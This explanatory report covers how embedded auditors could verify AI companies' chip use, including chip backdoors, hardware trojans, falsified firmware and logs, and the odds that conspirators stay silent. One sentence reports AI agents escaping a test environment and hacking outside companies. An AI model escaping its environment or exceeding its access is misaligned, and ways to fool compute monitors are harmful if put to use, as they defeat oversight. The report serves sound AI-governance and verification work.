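# Auditing AI companies' chips and datacenters with embedded auditors and existing hardware

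## What embedded auditors would check, and why existing chips matter

An embedded auditor is an outside examiner who works inside a company, with ongoing access to its machines, records and staff. In an AI company, the auditor mostly examines hardware. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips. The auditor tries to establish how many of these chips the company has, where they are and what they have been computing, so that outsiders don't have to rely on the company's own account.

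Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines this work as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. A safety test covers only the models that the company has shown to the auditor, but a careful account of chip use could reveal a model that the company had not shown.

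### Chips, clusters and datacenters

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, performs enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and Huawei also design AI chips. Unlike the graphics cards in gaming computers, these chips have fast links to other chips. A cluster is a set of chips wired together to share a job, and a datacenter is a building that houses one or more clusters.

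*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a current Nvidia rack, the NVL72, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, four to a tray, alongside ordinary processors and network cards. One network connects the racks, another carries traffic to storage and the internet, and a small management network lets operators monitor the machines' physical state. An auditor could in principle take readings from all three networks.

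The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, they adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, over thousands or millions of small updates. In inference, they use the weights, unchanged, to produce answers. Training a large model requires many chips to work together for weeks or months, while inference needs far less communication between chips and can run across many locations. The two can overlap, since some training methods have the model generate many answers and then update its weights on the best of them.

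Petrie and Aarne describe two older training runs that show the scale involved. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, using up to 21 million chip-hours in one 54-day stretch. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips over 56 days, using under 3 million chip-hours. Meta also counted 466 interruptions in its 54 days, more than eight a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. A cluster's record will therefore have many gaps even when the company is honest, and an auditor could not usefully treat every gap as suspicious.

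### Why rules on AI become rules on chips

AI development needs chips, data and algorithms, and only the chips are hard to copy or hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing hardware is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. The United Nations brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) adds that others can deny a party access to chips, that inspectors can measure computing power, and that few companies have large amounts of computing power. Electricity is also physical and measurable, but it has many uses besides AI.

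A rule may therefore refer to chips even when its purpose is something else. A government that wants early warning of dangerous models can require notice of any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations. A rule that lets companies offer only tested models to the public also requires checking the hardware, because somebody has to establish which model the chips are running. Observing from outside isn't enough. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse require the same machines and differ at most in code and data.

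Auditing chips has limits. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips each year, so a fixed compute threshold allows increasingly capable models. Someone who steals a trained model can run it on a handful of chips, too few for a chip audit to detect. Even a fully enforceable rule about the size of training runs can fail to address the danger its drafters had in mind.

### What there is to verify

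Verification means checking that a party follows the rules it has accepted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest breakdown of this task for AI. It covers agreements between states, but its scheme allows the party under examination to be a private company. First, the company under audit (the auditee) confidentially declares which large clusters it owns and what it used them for. The verifier must then establish four things.

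- **Declared uses are as claimed.** The company did run the job it reported, with the model, data and code it reported. A false declaration might present a forbidden training run as customer service.
- **Declared uses obey the rule.** A company can report honestly and still break the rule, for instance by openly deploying a model without a required approval and hoping that nobody notices.
- **Known clusters are fully accounted for.** No large job ran on a declared cluster without appearing in the declarations.
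- **No large clusters are hidden.** The company has no undeclared site, and no undeclared cluster inside a site that the verifier already knows.

If all four hold, every large use of chips was declared and compliant, so no large violation can have taken place. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues accept that smaller uses may go undetected.

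A company that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is least likely to catch it, so the whole regime's chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest check. Suppose auditors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only three times in ten. The company would use a hidden cluster, so its chance of being caught would be three in ten, and more effort spent checking declarations would not raise it. A company could also split a violation between a known cluster and a hidden one so that each part stays under the threshold. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the overall one.

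Few technical proposals cover all four. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cluster's traffic that helps with false declarations and with undeclared jobs on known machines, but it does not address hidden clusters. Embedded auditors have the same limitation, since someone stationed in one building can learn a lot about that building but not much about a warehouse two states away.

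Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each a family of methods that could in principle carry out every check on its own. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices. Network taps copy data passing between machines, and analog sensors record quantities such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These human layers need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group of cheats. The device layers need development, but some versions can be added to chips already installed. The on-chip layer needs the most development. Many chips have the relevant features, but Baker and colleagues expect present versions to be hackable, and robust ones might mean replacing the chips.

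An embedded auditor is better understood as someone who can use several of the six layers at once than as one of the layers. For example, the auditor could interview an engineer, read the power meter and ask why the reading doesn't match the engineer's account. The intelligence layer mostly does not apply, since a private examiner has no intelligence agents.

### How long new chips would take

Even if the best verification features belong inside the chip, chips that have them could take years to arrive. According to informal estimates from conversations with semiconductor companies, changing the die, the piece of silicon itself, takes more than two years. Some changes to the circuit board around it, such as adding a small controller, take a few months, while others depend on scarce parts like memory. Changing the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip or board, takes between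 a few weeks and two months, and engineers can do it at almost any point in production.

Existing chips would also keep working after new designs are introduced. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding verification hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older generation stops being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start. The second stage is this short because the stock of Nvidia computing power was growing about 2.3 times a year. At that pace, chips installed before a new generation's launch make up about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and about 4% after 3.9. If growth slows, the old chips matter for longer.

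Manufacturers who began in December 2026 would thus finish somewhere between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites statements in which leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic predict full automation of AI research by 2028. Those predictions may prove wrong, but anyone who takes them seriously can't count on the new chips being ready in time. Replacing existing chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that it would cost $120 billion to replace just four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each.

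### What existing hardware allows

"Existing hardware" here means AI chips already made or in production, without redesign. Auditors can fit meters, seals, cameras and network taps around the machines, so they don't have to rely only on data from the chips themselves. The manufacturer can also supply new firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe further options, such as plugging a monitoring device into a spare slot in the server or replacing the network card with one that also keeps records.

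Manufacturers can make board-level changes to chips that are still in production. For example, a small controller on the board could compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each set of model weights sent to the chip. Millions of different fingerprints would mean the weights are changing and the chip is probably training. A few thousand would suggest inference. The method is imperfect, but it might help an auditor tell training from inference without any change to the die.

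Auditors who rely on existing hardware cannot get a strong guarantee from the chip itself. Some older chips lack the security features needed for this. Newer ones such as the H100 can isolate a job and sign a statement about the software they are running, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this technology still needs research and development before regulators could depend on it. Firmware has a related weakness because it relies on the chip's existing protections, which a physical attack may defeat.

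The contrast is with hardware built for the purpose. Petrie and Aarne's design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, pairs each AI chip with a "guarantee processor" that watches the chip's work and checks it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both. In the strongest version the processor sits directly in the path of the data, so that the verifier need not trust the AI chip at all, and the enclosure permanently disables the chip if anyone breaks in. Such a system could prevent a forbidden job from running. (The proposal also includes versions for retrofitting to installed chips, so the contrast is one of degree.)

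Whether auditors need all that depends on their purpose. Hardware meant to bind a company's future behavior by technical means must be able to block prohibited uses. Petrie and Aarne think that hardware meant to help find out what a company has done is good enough if tampering with many devices would leave traces. An embedded auditor finds out what the company has done and leaves punishment to regulators and courts. This is the main reason to think existing chips might be good enough, but it holds only where a regulator or court is able and willing to act on the auditor's findings.

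### The company track and the state track

It also depends on who might cheat. The company track is verification designed to withstand cheating by a company acting without a government's help. The state track has to withstand cheating by a government, or by a company with a government's help.

Most of the literature is about verification between states. Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the systems under inspection. They conclude that compliance with rules on datacenter computation can't be verified today, but probably could be after about five years of serious effort. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that inspectors could retrofit to existing clusters, also for states that don't trust each other.

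Unlike a state, a company is subject to a domestic regulator, which Shavit notes can impose civil and criminal penalties and require record-keeping. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, whereas a state could assign hundreds of specialists and might influence the design of the verification equipment. Both would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. The five-year estimate is for the harder problem of verifying states, so it is not a reason to put off audits of companies.

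### How the idea developed

The hardware firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, traces the field to 2020, when Miles Brundage and colleagues from industry, universities and think tanks called for experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make claims about AI development checkable. Three years later, Shavit proposed a concrete design. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory, the company would keep a record of each training run that could explain the snapshots, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips.

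Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, widened the list to ten methods, from satellite images to inspections of AI developers. They thought datacenter inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. The long reports by Petrie and Aarne, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues followed in 2025.

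Support for a way to slow AI development grew in the summer of 2026. On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading lab to ask openly for a way to pause AI development everywhere at once (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of the leading labs published a letter (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter eventually passed 1,300 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

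The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown now, and they did not define "pace". IFP proposes identifying the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and, past a set threshold, encouraging companies to move chips and staff from that work to safety research or to serving customers. If a company agreed, someone would have to check that the chips had moved. Knowing whether the chips were running training or inference would not be enough, because an AI system doing research for its owner is also performing inference. The auditor would need to know which model was running and for whom.

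Engineers have started to build the tools on current and recent chips. Amodo is testing a system that re-computes recorded work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings, including failures.

### The order of the work

Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can carry out many checks in parallel. In a first audit, though, most steps depend on an earlier result, so they have to be done in order.

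1. Decide which opponent the audit must withstand, and in particular whether the company could make its own chips misreport what they do.
2. Appoint auditors whose pay and position do not depend on pleasing the company.
3. Settle what they may see, up to inspection of the whole lab, and how they will protect the company's secrets.
4. Count the chips and keep track of them. Without a total, no later figure for undeclared use means anything.
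5. Compare the computation those chips could have done with the computation that the company declared, and re-run a sample of the declared jobs.
6. Take measurements that do not pass through the company's own records, and look for disagreement.
7. Have a red team plant harmless violations, and see how many the auditors find.

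## Why a company is less able than a state to backdoor its own chips

An auditor who takes readings from a chip depends on the chip to report correctly. If a company could alter its chips to report being idle while training a model, those readings would be worthless and the auditor would have to measure something else. The auditor therefore first needs to establish whether an opponent could alter its chips in this way.

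A company acting alone would find it very hard to hide a backdoor in a chip's silicon, while a state might manage it. This claim is fairly well supported for companies that buy their chips, but much less so for companies that design their own. The difficulty of altering silicon also doesn't protect against changes to the software around the chip, which any company can make.

### Two kinds of backdoor

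The word "backdoor" has two meanings. The more familiar one is secret access that lets someone at the chip's designer, or in the designer's government, spy on the chip's owner or switch the chip off after it is sold. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator raised this worry about the H20, an Nvidia AI chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that the regulator had met Nvidia over "serious security issues". The regulator cited unnamed American experts for the claim that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, said he was skeptical because the announcement contained so little detail.

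The second kind is a hidden function that lets the chip's owner deceive an auditor. An owner who suspects the maker of spying will help investigators take the chip apart, but an owner who is using a backdoor against an auditor will hinder them. A designer can build secret access for itself without telling anyone, whereas a company that buys its chips can get a function for deceiving auditors only if the designer helps or someone makes the change without the designer noticing. From here on, "chip backdoor" means only this second kind.

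Nvidia's H100 already measures its own arithmetic operations, memory accesses, network traffic and power use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A fairly simple backdoor would be a hidden circuit that makes those measurements read low. A more ambitious one could make the chip sign a false statement about the software it was running. Either would have to work on thousands of chips for months, because auditors aren't concerned with smaller violations. It would also need a trigger, so that the chip gave accurate reports whenever the auditor ran a test job and false ones the rest of the time.

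### From design to datacenter

Hardly any company makes a whole chip by itself. *SALTY* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden circuits, lists Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom among the "fabless" firms, which design chips but rely on others to make them. These firms often license design blocks from suppliers around the world, combine them with their own designs, and send the result out for fabrication, testing and packaging.

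A chip design begins as code describing what the circuits should do. Software turns the code into a list of logic gates and connections, and then into a layout, an exact drawing of every layer of the chip. Much of the layout consists of standard cells, small stock circuits that each perform one logical operation. A factory called a foundry makes masks from the layout and uses them to print the pattern onto silicon. Testers then check the finished pieces, called dies. A packaging firm encloses each die, someone loads secret keys into it, and a server maker mounts it on a board. Finally, the datacenter's operator installs the machine with its firmware and drivers.

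*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, examines where in this sequence someone could add a hardware trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in the chip. It concludes that this could happen only during design, the merging of outside blocks, or manufacturing, and that packaging is too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, lists packaging as a point where a state could insert a backdoor. The two papers are consistent if the packager adds a component beside the die without changing the die itself.

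Rekhi and colleagues also rank the possible culprits. A conspiracy of everyone involved in the three stages scores 10 on their scale, one without the manufacturer scores 8, and one without the designer scores 6. The scores are a ranking, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A good trojan stays dormant until it receives a very rare input, and the designer knows the circuit well enough to choose one. The manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into someone else's finished layout, where it is easier to detect. Testers cannot insert a trojan, but a corrupt tester can let altered chips through.

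The table below lists these stages in order. The last three columns are inferences from who holds the files, keys and machines at each stage, and nobody has tested them by experiment.

| Stage | Who controls it | What a hidden change would take | Company that buys chips | Company that designs chips | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip designer | Adding a circuit to the design files and getting it past colleagues' reviews | No, unless it corrupts the designer's staff | Yes | Yes, if the designer is within its reach |
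| Outside design blocks | Firms that license blocks | Altering a block before or after the designer merges it | No | Yes, after the block arrives | Yes, through a licensor it controls |
| Fabrication | The foundry | Altering layout files, masks or the process itself | Only by bribery or hacking | Not at the foundry, but it writes the files that the foundry prints | Yes, by compelling or infiltrating the foundry |
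| Testing and loading of keys | The designer and its contractors | Passing altered chips, or copying secret keys | No | Yes | Yes |
| Packaging | A packaging firm | Adding or swapping a component beside the die | No | With the packager's help | Yes |
| Board and server | Server makers, sometimes working to the buyer's specification | Adding or replacing a part | Possible for a large buyer | Yes | Yes |
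| Firmware | The designer, who signs it | The signing key, or a flaw in the check for signatures | Only through a flaw | Yes, it holds the key | Yes, by compelling the designer |
| Drivers, logs and daily operation | The company running the datacenter | An administrator's password | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company that buys its chips can't backdoor them until about the point where they go into servers, but a company that designs chips can do so at nearly every stage.

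States differ widely in their ability to backdoor chips. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors, so a government without one of their foundries on its territory can't simply order them to cooperate. It would have to infiltrate a foreign foundry or use less advanced chips made at home.

### How people look for hidden circuits

Inspectors can't yet reliably find trojans in a modern AI chip, so it matters a lot who had the opportunity to insert them.

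Feeding a chip inputs and checking its outputs fails to catch a dormant circuit. If a trojan activates only when it receives one particular 64-bit pattern, a tester who tried a billion patterns a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Another method is to measure power use, timing or other physical side effects and compare them with what the design should produce, but noise hides small trojans. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such measurements can typically detect a trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the whole design. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so at that ratio the smallest detectable trojan would have between 8 million and 80 million. One published design for a security block that checks digital signatures needs about 40,000 transistors. Methods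 have probably improved since 2015, but they would need to have become at least 200 times more sensitive to detect a trojan of that size.

The most direct way to check a chip for tampering is to strip off its layers, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 test of this method on four chips of different generations. Because the researchers couldn't plant trojans in existing chips, one of them secretly altered the design files, and the others looked for mismatches between the files and the chips. They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip, which had the smallest features. The method also wrongly flagged about 500 cells out of more than 1.5 million.

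That is a good result for chips of that size, but leading AI chips are far larger and are made with much finer processes. One false alarm per 3,000 cells would mean more than 300,000 false alarms on a chip with a billion cells. Dirt is also a problem, since a single speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometer chip.

Better software can solve part of this. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the Bochum pictures with an improved method and missed none of the planted changes. But they also found a problem that better software can't fix, because in all four generations some pairs of cells do different things but look the same, or almost the same, in the pictures. Most of these pairs are opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 along unchanged. The problem was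 worst in the 28-nanometer generation. By swapping only look-alike cells, they built a working backdoor into Ibex, a small open-source processor core, which gave an ordinary program rights that only trusted software should have.

This matters for auditing because AI chips contain small control processors that run their firmware. If swapping a few cells let a cheater's own software take over one of these processors, the cheater wouldn't need to build an elaborate circuit to deceive auditors. As a cheap defense, Dorschel and colleagues suggest that designers identify the look-alike pairs in advance and avoid using them. They also note that more expensive imaging, which shows the chemical treatment of the silicon, can distinguish some of the pairs. *Two Countermeasures* describes that kind of inspection as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large modern designs.

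Imaging at this resolution also destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If every chip in a production run carries the same trojan, examining one is enough, provided the inspectors can recognize the trojan. If only one chip in ten carries it, they need to examine 29 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trojan. At $30,000 per H100, those chips would cost $870,000, not counting the microscope. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could work faster by scanning only the parts that matter, such as the security module, and by stripping different copies of the chip down to different layers at the same time.

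None of this helps much if the designer is the suspect, because the backdoor could be in the layout itself, and a chip that matched the layout perfectly would still contain it. Inspectors would have to understand the design or prove mathematically that it does only what it should, which is very laborious for anything complex. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews the available countermeasures, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several and concentrating on the most critical chips.

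An auditor therefore can't obtain proof that a chip is clean. Confidence has to come from an argument about who could have altered it.

### How good is the argument?

The argument has five premises, and they are not equally strong.

The structure of the chip industry is public, so there is good evidence that buyers control neither design nor fabrication. But a company without that control could still get access to the design files. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one person with such access is enough to swap cells. An AI company could bribe a foundry employee, or hire an outsider to break into the foundry's storage or intercept the files on their way there.

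It is less clear what the company would gain by paying a foundry worker to alter the chips. The masks print the same pattern on every chip, so the altered cells would also end up in the chips of every other customer, including the company's competitors. The company would also have to know which cells to swap. A foundry worker has the layout but doesn't understand it as the designer does, so the company would probably need a second insider at the designer. These obstacles make the attack unattractive but don't rule it out, and this part of the case is based on reasoning, not evidence.

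The next premise is that suppliers have other customers to keep and legal liability to avoid. The support for this is also mostly reasoning. A designer that helped one customer deceive auditors would give all its other customers a reason to distrust its chips, and that loss of trust would outweigh any single sale. The H20 episode offers a little evidence, since a vague accusation was enough to bring Nvidia before the regulator of a large market. However, suppliers aren't always independent of their customers. Google and Amazon, for example, have both invested in Anthropic, which uses their chips.

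Long lead times may be the best protection for chips already installed. Changing the die takes more than two years, so a company with such a backdoor in chips running today would have had to start in 2024 or earlier. It would have had to guess that audits were coming and which readings the auditors would take, and persuade a designer to build the deception into a product.

This protection is temporary, because anyone who starts designing a chip now knows that auditors may examine it. In this respect, an older chip with weak security features may deserve more trust than a new chip with strong ones. Lead times also don't prevent firmware changes, which take only weeks.

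Another premise is that many people would have to keep the secret, which applies more to using the backdoor than to inserting it. The published work on trojans doesn't show that insertion takes many people. Dorschel's case involves a lone employee, and *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which 23 chip designers tried to secure layouts against a red team of three. To use the backdoor, the company would need many people to schedule the secret training run, repair the machines when they fail, and study the resulting model. They wouldn't all need to know about the altered chips, but they might notice that their work never appears in the company's declarations.

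The last premise is that companies lack a state's legal power to compel suppliers and silence staff. A company can't order a foundry to alter a mask, and it can't jail an engineer who talks. Baker and colleagues design for a case in which a government has organized the chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to collude against the verifier. They observe that this rules out many of the usual ways of gaining assurance, which rely on trusting at least one of those parties. If a company is acting alone, an auditor can normally still trust one of them.

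The difference between a company and a state is large, but it is a matter of degree, because companies also have some power over their staff. They can sue people, dismiss them or withhold their shares. Baker and colleagues mention that leading AI companies have in some cases suppressed whistleblowers.

### Three tiers of attacker

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reaches a similar view by sorting attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors, in the lowest tier, mostly attack a system's logic by modifying weakly protected firmware, disguising their workloads, or exploiting mistakes in license-checking code. Well-resourced groups outside government, in the middle tier, can also attack some chips physically, for example by disturbing the voltage at the right moment to make a security check fail. States, in the top tier, can edit circuits with ion beams and reverse-engineer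 whole chips.

Even a state couldn't tamper with thousands of chips by hand, but one backdoor inserted at the design stage or the foundry spreads to a whole production run. The taxonomy therefore treats supply-chain compromise as the more serious danger from states. The suggested standard of protection follows the same reasoning, requiring that cheating cost more than complying for the two lower tiers and that any attack by a state leave traces inspectors can find.

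A frontier AI company doesn't fit neatly into the lowest tier. That tier describes firms that want to avoid fees or paperwork, and a company with billions of dollars, excellent engineers and permanent physical possession of the chips could do much of what the middle tier can. Equipment for voltage attacks is on sale commercially. The H100's security features won't stop such a company either, because Nvidia built them to protect cloud customers from one another and they do not protect the chip from a physical attack. The company's main difficulty is scale. It might break one chip in a laboratory, but hiding a large training run would take the same treatment on thousands of chips, in a building where auditors work. (A secret key extracted from one chip is still worth having, since it could be used to forge that chip's signature.)

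In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) repeat skeptics' warning that the Chinese government could fake workloads by extracting keys from chips or flipping bits with lasers. They don't dispute the warning. They reply that it would be nice to have tools that even states couldn't defeat, but that human inspectors inside the companies can do the job without them.

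### How long can thirty people keep a secret?

Invented numbers can illustrate how the risk of exposure grows with time. Suppose 30 people know about a chip backdoor, and each has a 2% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. The probability that all of them stay silent for a year is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so the chance of exposure in the first year is about 45%. Over three years, that chance rises to 84%. A backdoor in silicon must stay secret for longer, perhaps through two years of development and four of use. Over those six years, the chance of exposure is 97%.

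Nearly all of this apparent advantage for auditors depends on the assumption that the 30 people act independently. But the company chose them, perhaps for their loyalty, and they may share a belief that the project is justified or a fear of the same boss. If one of them is willing to stay silent, the others probably are too.

The table's third and fourth rows show how much this can matter. An average person still has a 2% chance of reporting each year, as in the first row. The only change is that willingness to report varies between groups, so some groups are loyal throughout and others are not.

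| Who knows, and how they behave | Exposed within 1 year | Exposed within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people, each with an independent 2% yearly chance of reporting | 45% | 84% |
| 5 people, each with an independent 2% chance | 10% | 26% |
| 30 people. Half of all such groups are loyal (0.2% each), half are not (3.8% each) | 37% | 57% |
| 30 people. Nine groups in ten never report, and in the tenth each person has a 20% chance | 10% | 10% |
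| 30 people whom fear has cut to a 0.2% chance each | 6% | 16% |

In the fourth row, the chance of exposure stays at 10% however long the scheme runs, because a disloyal group gives itself away almost immediately and a loyal one never does. Letting more people in on the secret wouldn't raise that chance either. A company that is good at picking loyal groups is in roughly this position.

The last row is closer to a state's position. A government that can imprison people or threaten their families makes everyone less willing to report at the same time, and it may also be the body they would have reported to. A company's employees can go to a regulator, a court, a journalist or a competitor that would like to hire them.

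Correlation between employees' decisions can also help the auditor. One resignation can prompt others, and staff who discuss their doubts may decide to act together. The July 2026 letter on pacing AI development suggests that many employees care about the matter and will speak publicly. But it is weak evidence that they would blow the whistle, because signing a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed can't have taken much courage.

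A scheme that needs many people for many years is riskier for the cheater than one that needs a few people for a few months, so an auditor should expect the second kind. The calculation supports this comparison, but it would be unwise to put a particular number on the chance that a scheme stays secret.

### Companies that design their own chips

Google trains its Gemini models on chips that it designed. Several of the reasons a company is less able than a state to backdoor its own chips don't apply to an auditee like this. It controls the design, and it is its own supplier, so there is no independent supplier with a reputation to protect. The foundry is still a separate firm, but that offers little protection because its job is to manufacture whatever design it receives.

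Rekhi and colleagues rank designers as the most dangerous party, and that ranking applies fully here. Baker and colleagues point out that an untrusted designer could sign a dishonest firmware update, because the designer normally holds the signing keys. They note that it also supplies the reference values against which an auditor would compare the firmware. They suggest that the company and the verifier instead produce these values together, by simulating an honest start-up on a system that both can rely on.

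A designer can also cheat without a trojan by lying about its chip's speed. If a company understated the speed by a fifth, an auditor who multiplied the number of chips by their speed and by hours would miss a fifth of the company's computing power. Baker and colleagues propose comparing a new chip with known ones, or taking it apart and working out its speed from the circuits. Comparison is much easier, but an auditor has little to compare if no outsider has ever owned the chip.

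Even such a company is unlikely to have put a backdoor aimed at auditors in chips it designed before it expected audits. As with any chip team, someone might also reveal the backdoor. If the company sells or rents the chip to others, a backdoor also puts its reputation with them at risk, though a dormant trojan might never cause those customers any trouble.

Nvidia supplies chips to most of the companies that auditors would examine, and it also develops its own AI models. When auditors examine one of its ordinary customers, Nvidia can help by confirming a chip's specifications and providing fingerprints of the genuine firmware. When they examine Nvidia itself, they should treat it like Google. When Nvidia has a financial stake in the company under audit, auditors have to judge how much the stake is worth compared with the rest of Nvidia's business.

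### The easier way to cheat

The most serious objection is that a company could falsify a chip's readings without altering the chip. Readings usually pass through firmware, a driver on the server's main processor, and a monitoring program before reaching a log, and the company runs all of these. It could patch the monitoring program so that hours spent on a secret job appeared under a declared one, or edit the log afterward. A few administrators could make either change in a week and undo it before an inspection.

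Firmware is the best protected of these layers. Before a modern AI chip starts, it checks that its firmware has the designer's signature, a procedure called secure boot, and the buyer doesn't have the key needed to sign altered firmware. But Baker and colleagues note that owners can often turn secure boot off, and that manufacturers' attempts to prevent this have had exploitable flaws. The firmware also reports on itself, so a malicious version might hide its own changes. To rule that out, an inspector may have to take the chip apart and read the memory that holds the first code to run. Some of that code is fixed permanently during manufacture, so updates can't repair flaws in it.

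The H100's existing performance counters have a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as the cheapest way to measure computation on the chip, but also the weakest against a determined cheat. Engineers designed the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware.

So a die without a backdoor is of limited use to an auditor unless its readings can reach the auditor without the company changing them. Attestation, in which the chip signs its statements, is meant to ensure this.

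### What an auditor can rely on

Baker and colleagues point out that some checks become unnecessary if the verifier trusts certain suppliers. A verifier who trusts the chip's designer doesn't have to check that the chip's layout matches its design, and one who trusts the counters on the chip doesn't need separate sensors to estimate how much computing took place.

When a company buys its chips, an auditor can reasonably trust the chip design, because the designer is probably honest, but not the counter readings, which pass through software the company controls. The auditor can assume that the die has the speed its designer states, carries the identity it received at the factory, and contains no circuit built to deceive auditors. The auditor should not assume that the firmware is genuine until someone has checked it, and should treat information from drivers, monitoring programs and logs as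 the company's own claims.

Even the assumptions about the die hold only under certain conditions:

- The chip's designer is independent of the auditee, with no large financial stake in it.
- The chips come from the ordinary product line and not from a batch made specially for the auditee.
- The auditor gets specifications and firmware fingerprints directly from the designer, without the auditee in between.
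- Nobody has had unsupervised time to open or modify large numbers of chips since the audit began.
- No government is helping the company.

If the last condition fails, most of the others stop meaning much, because a government may be able to direct the designer as well.

If a company designs its own chips, the auditor should trust the chips' own readings about as much as the company's logs, and rely on measurements taken outside the chip. These can still reveal hidden activity, because even a trojan that falsifies a chip's counters can't make the chip do arithmetic without electricity. Backdoors in the auditor's own instruments are easier to guard against. Baker and colleagues suggest buying the instruments from suppliers that the verifier trusts, and running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, so that a backdoor in one device would make its results differ from the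 others.

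## Appointing auditors and keeping them independent

Measurements that a company can't alter are of little use if the auditor who reads them needs the company's goodwill. An auditor might overlook a discrepancy to keep a contract, to get a job at the company later, or because the company's engineers have always been helpful. Before auditors enter a datacenter, written rules should state who employs, selects, pays and dismisses them, how long they stay, and who receives their reports. Other industries have tried most of the possible arrangements, and the best evidence is about who selects and pays the auditors.

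### Who selects and pays

In most auditing, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that might pollute heavily must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

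The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, plants were randomly assigned auditors instead of choosing their own. The auditors received a flat rate from a central pool. Technicians returned to repeat a random fifth of the readings, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. Finally, an independent team measured emissions at plants in both groups.

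Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was mostly the incentives and not a few dishonest firms. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

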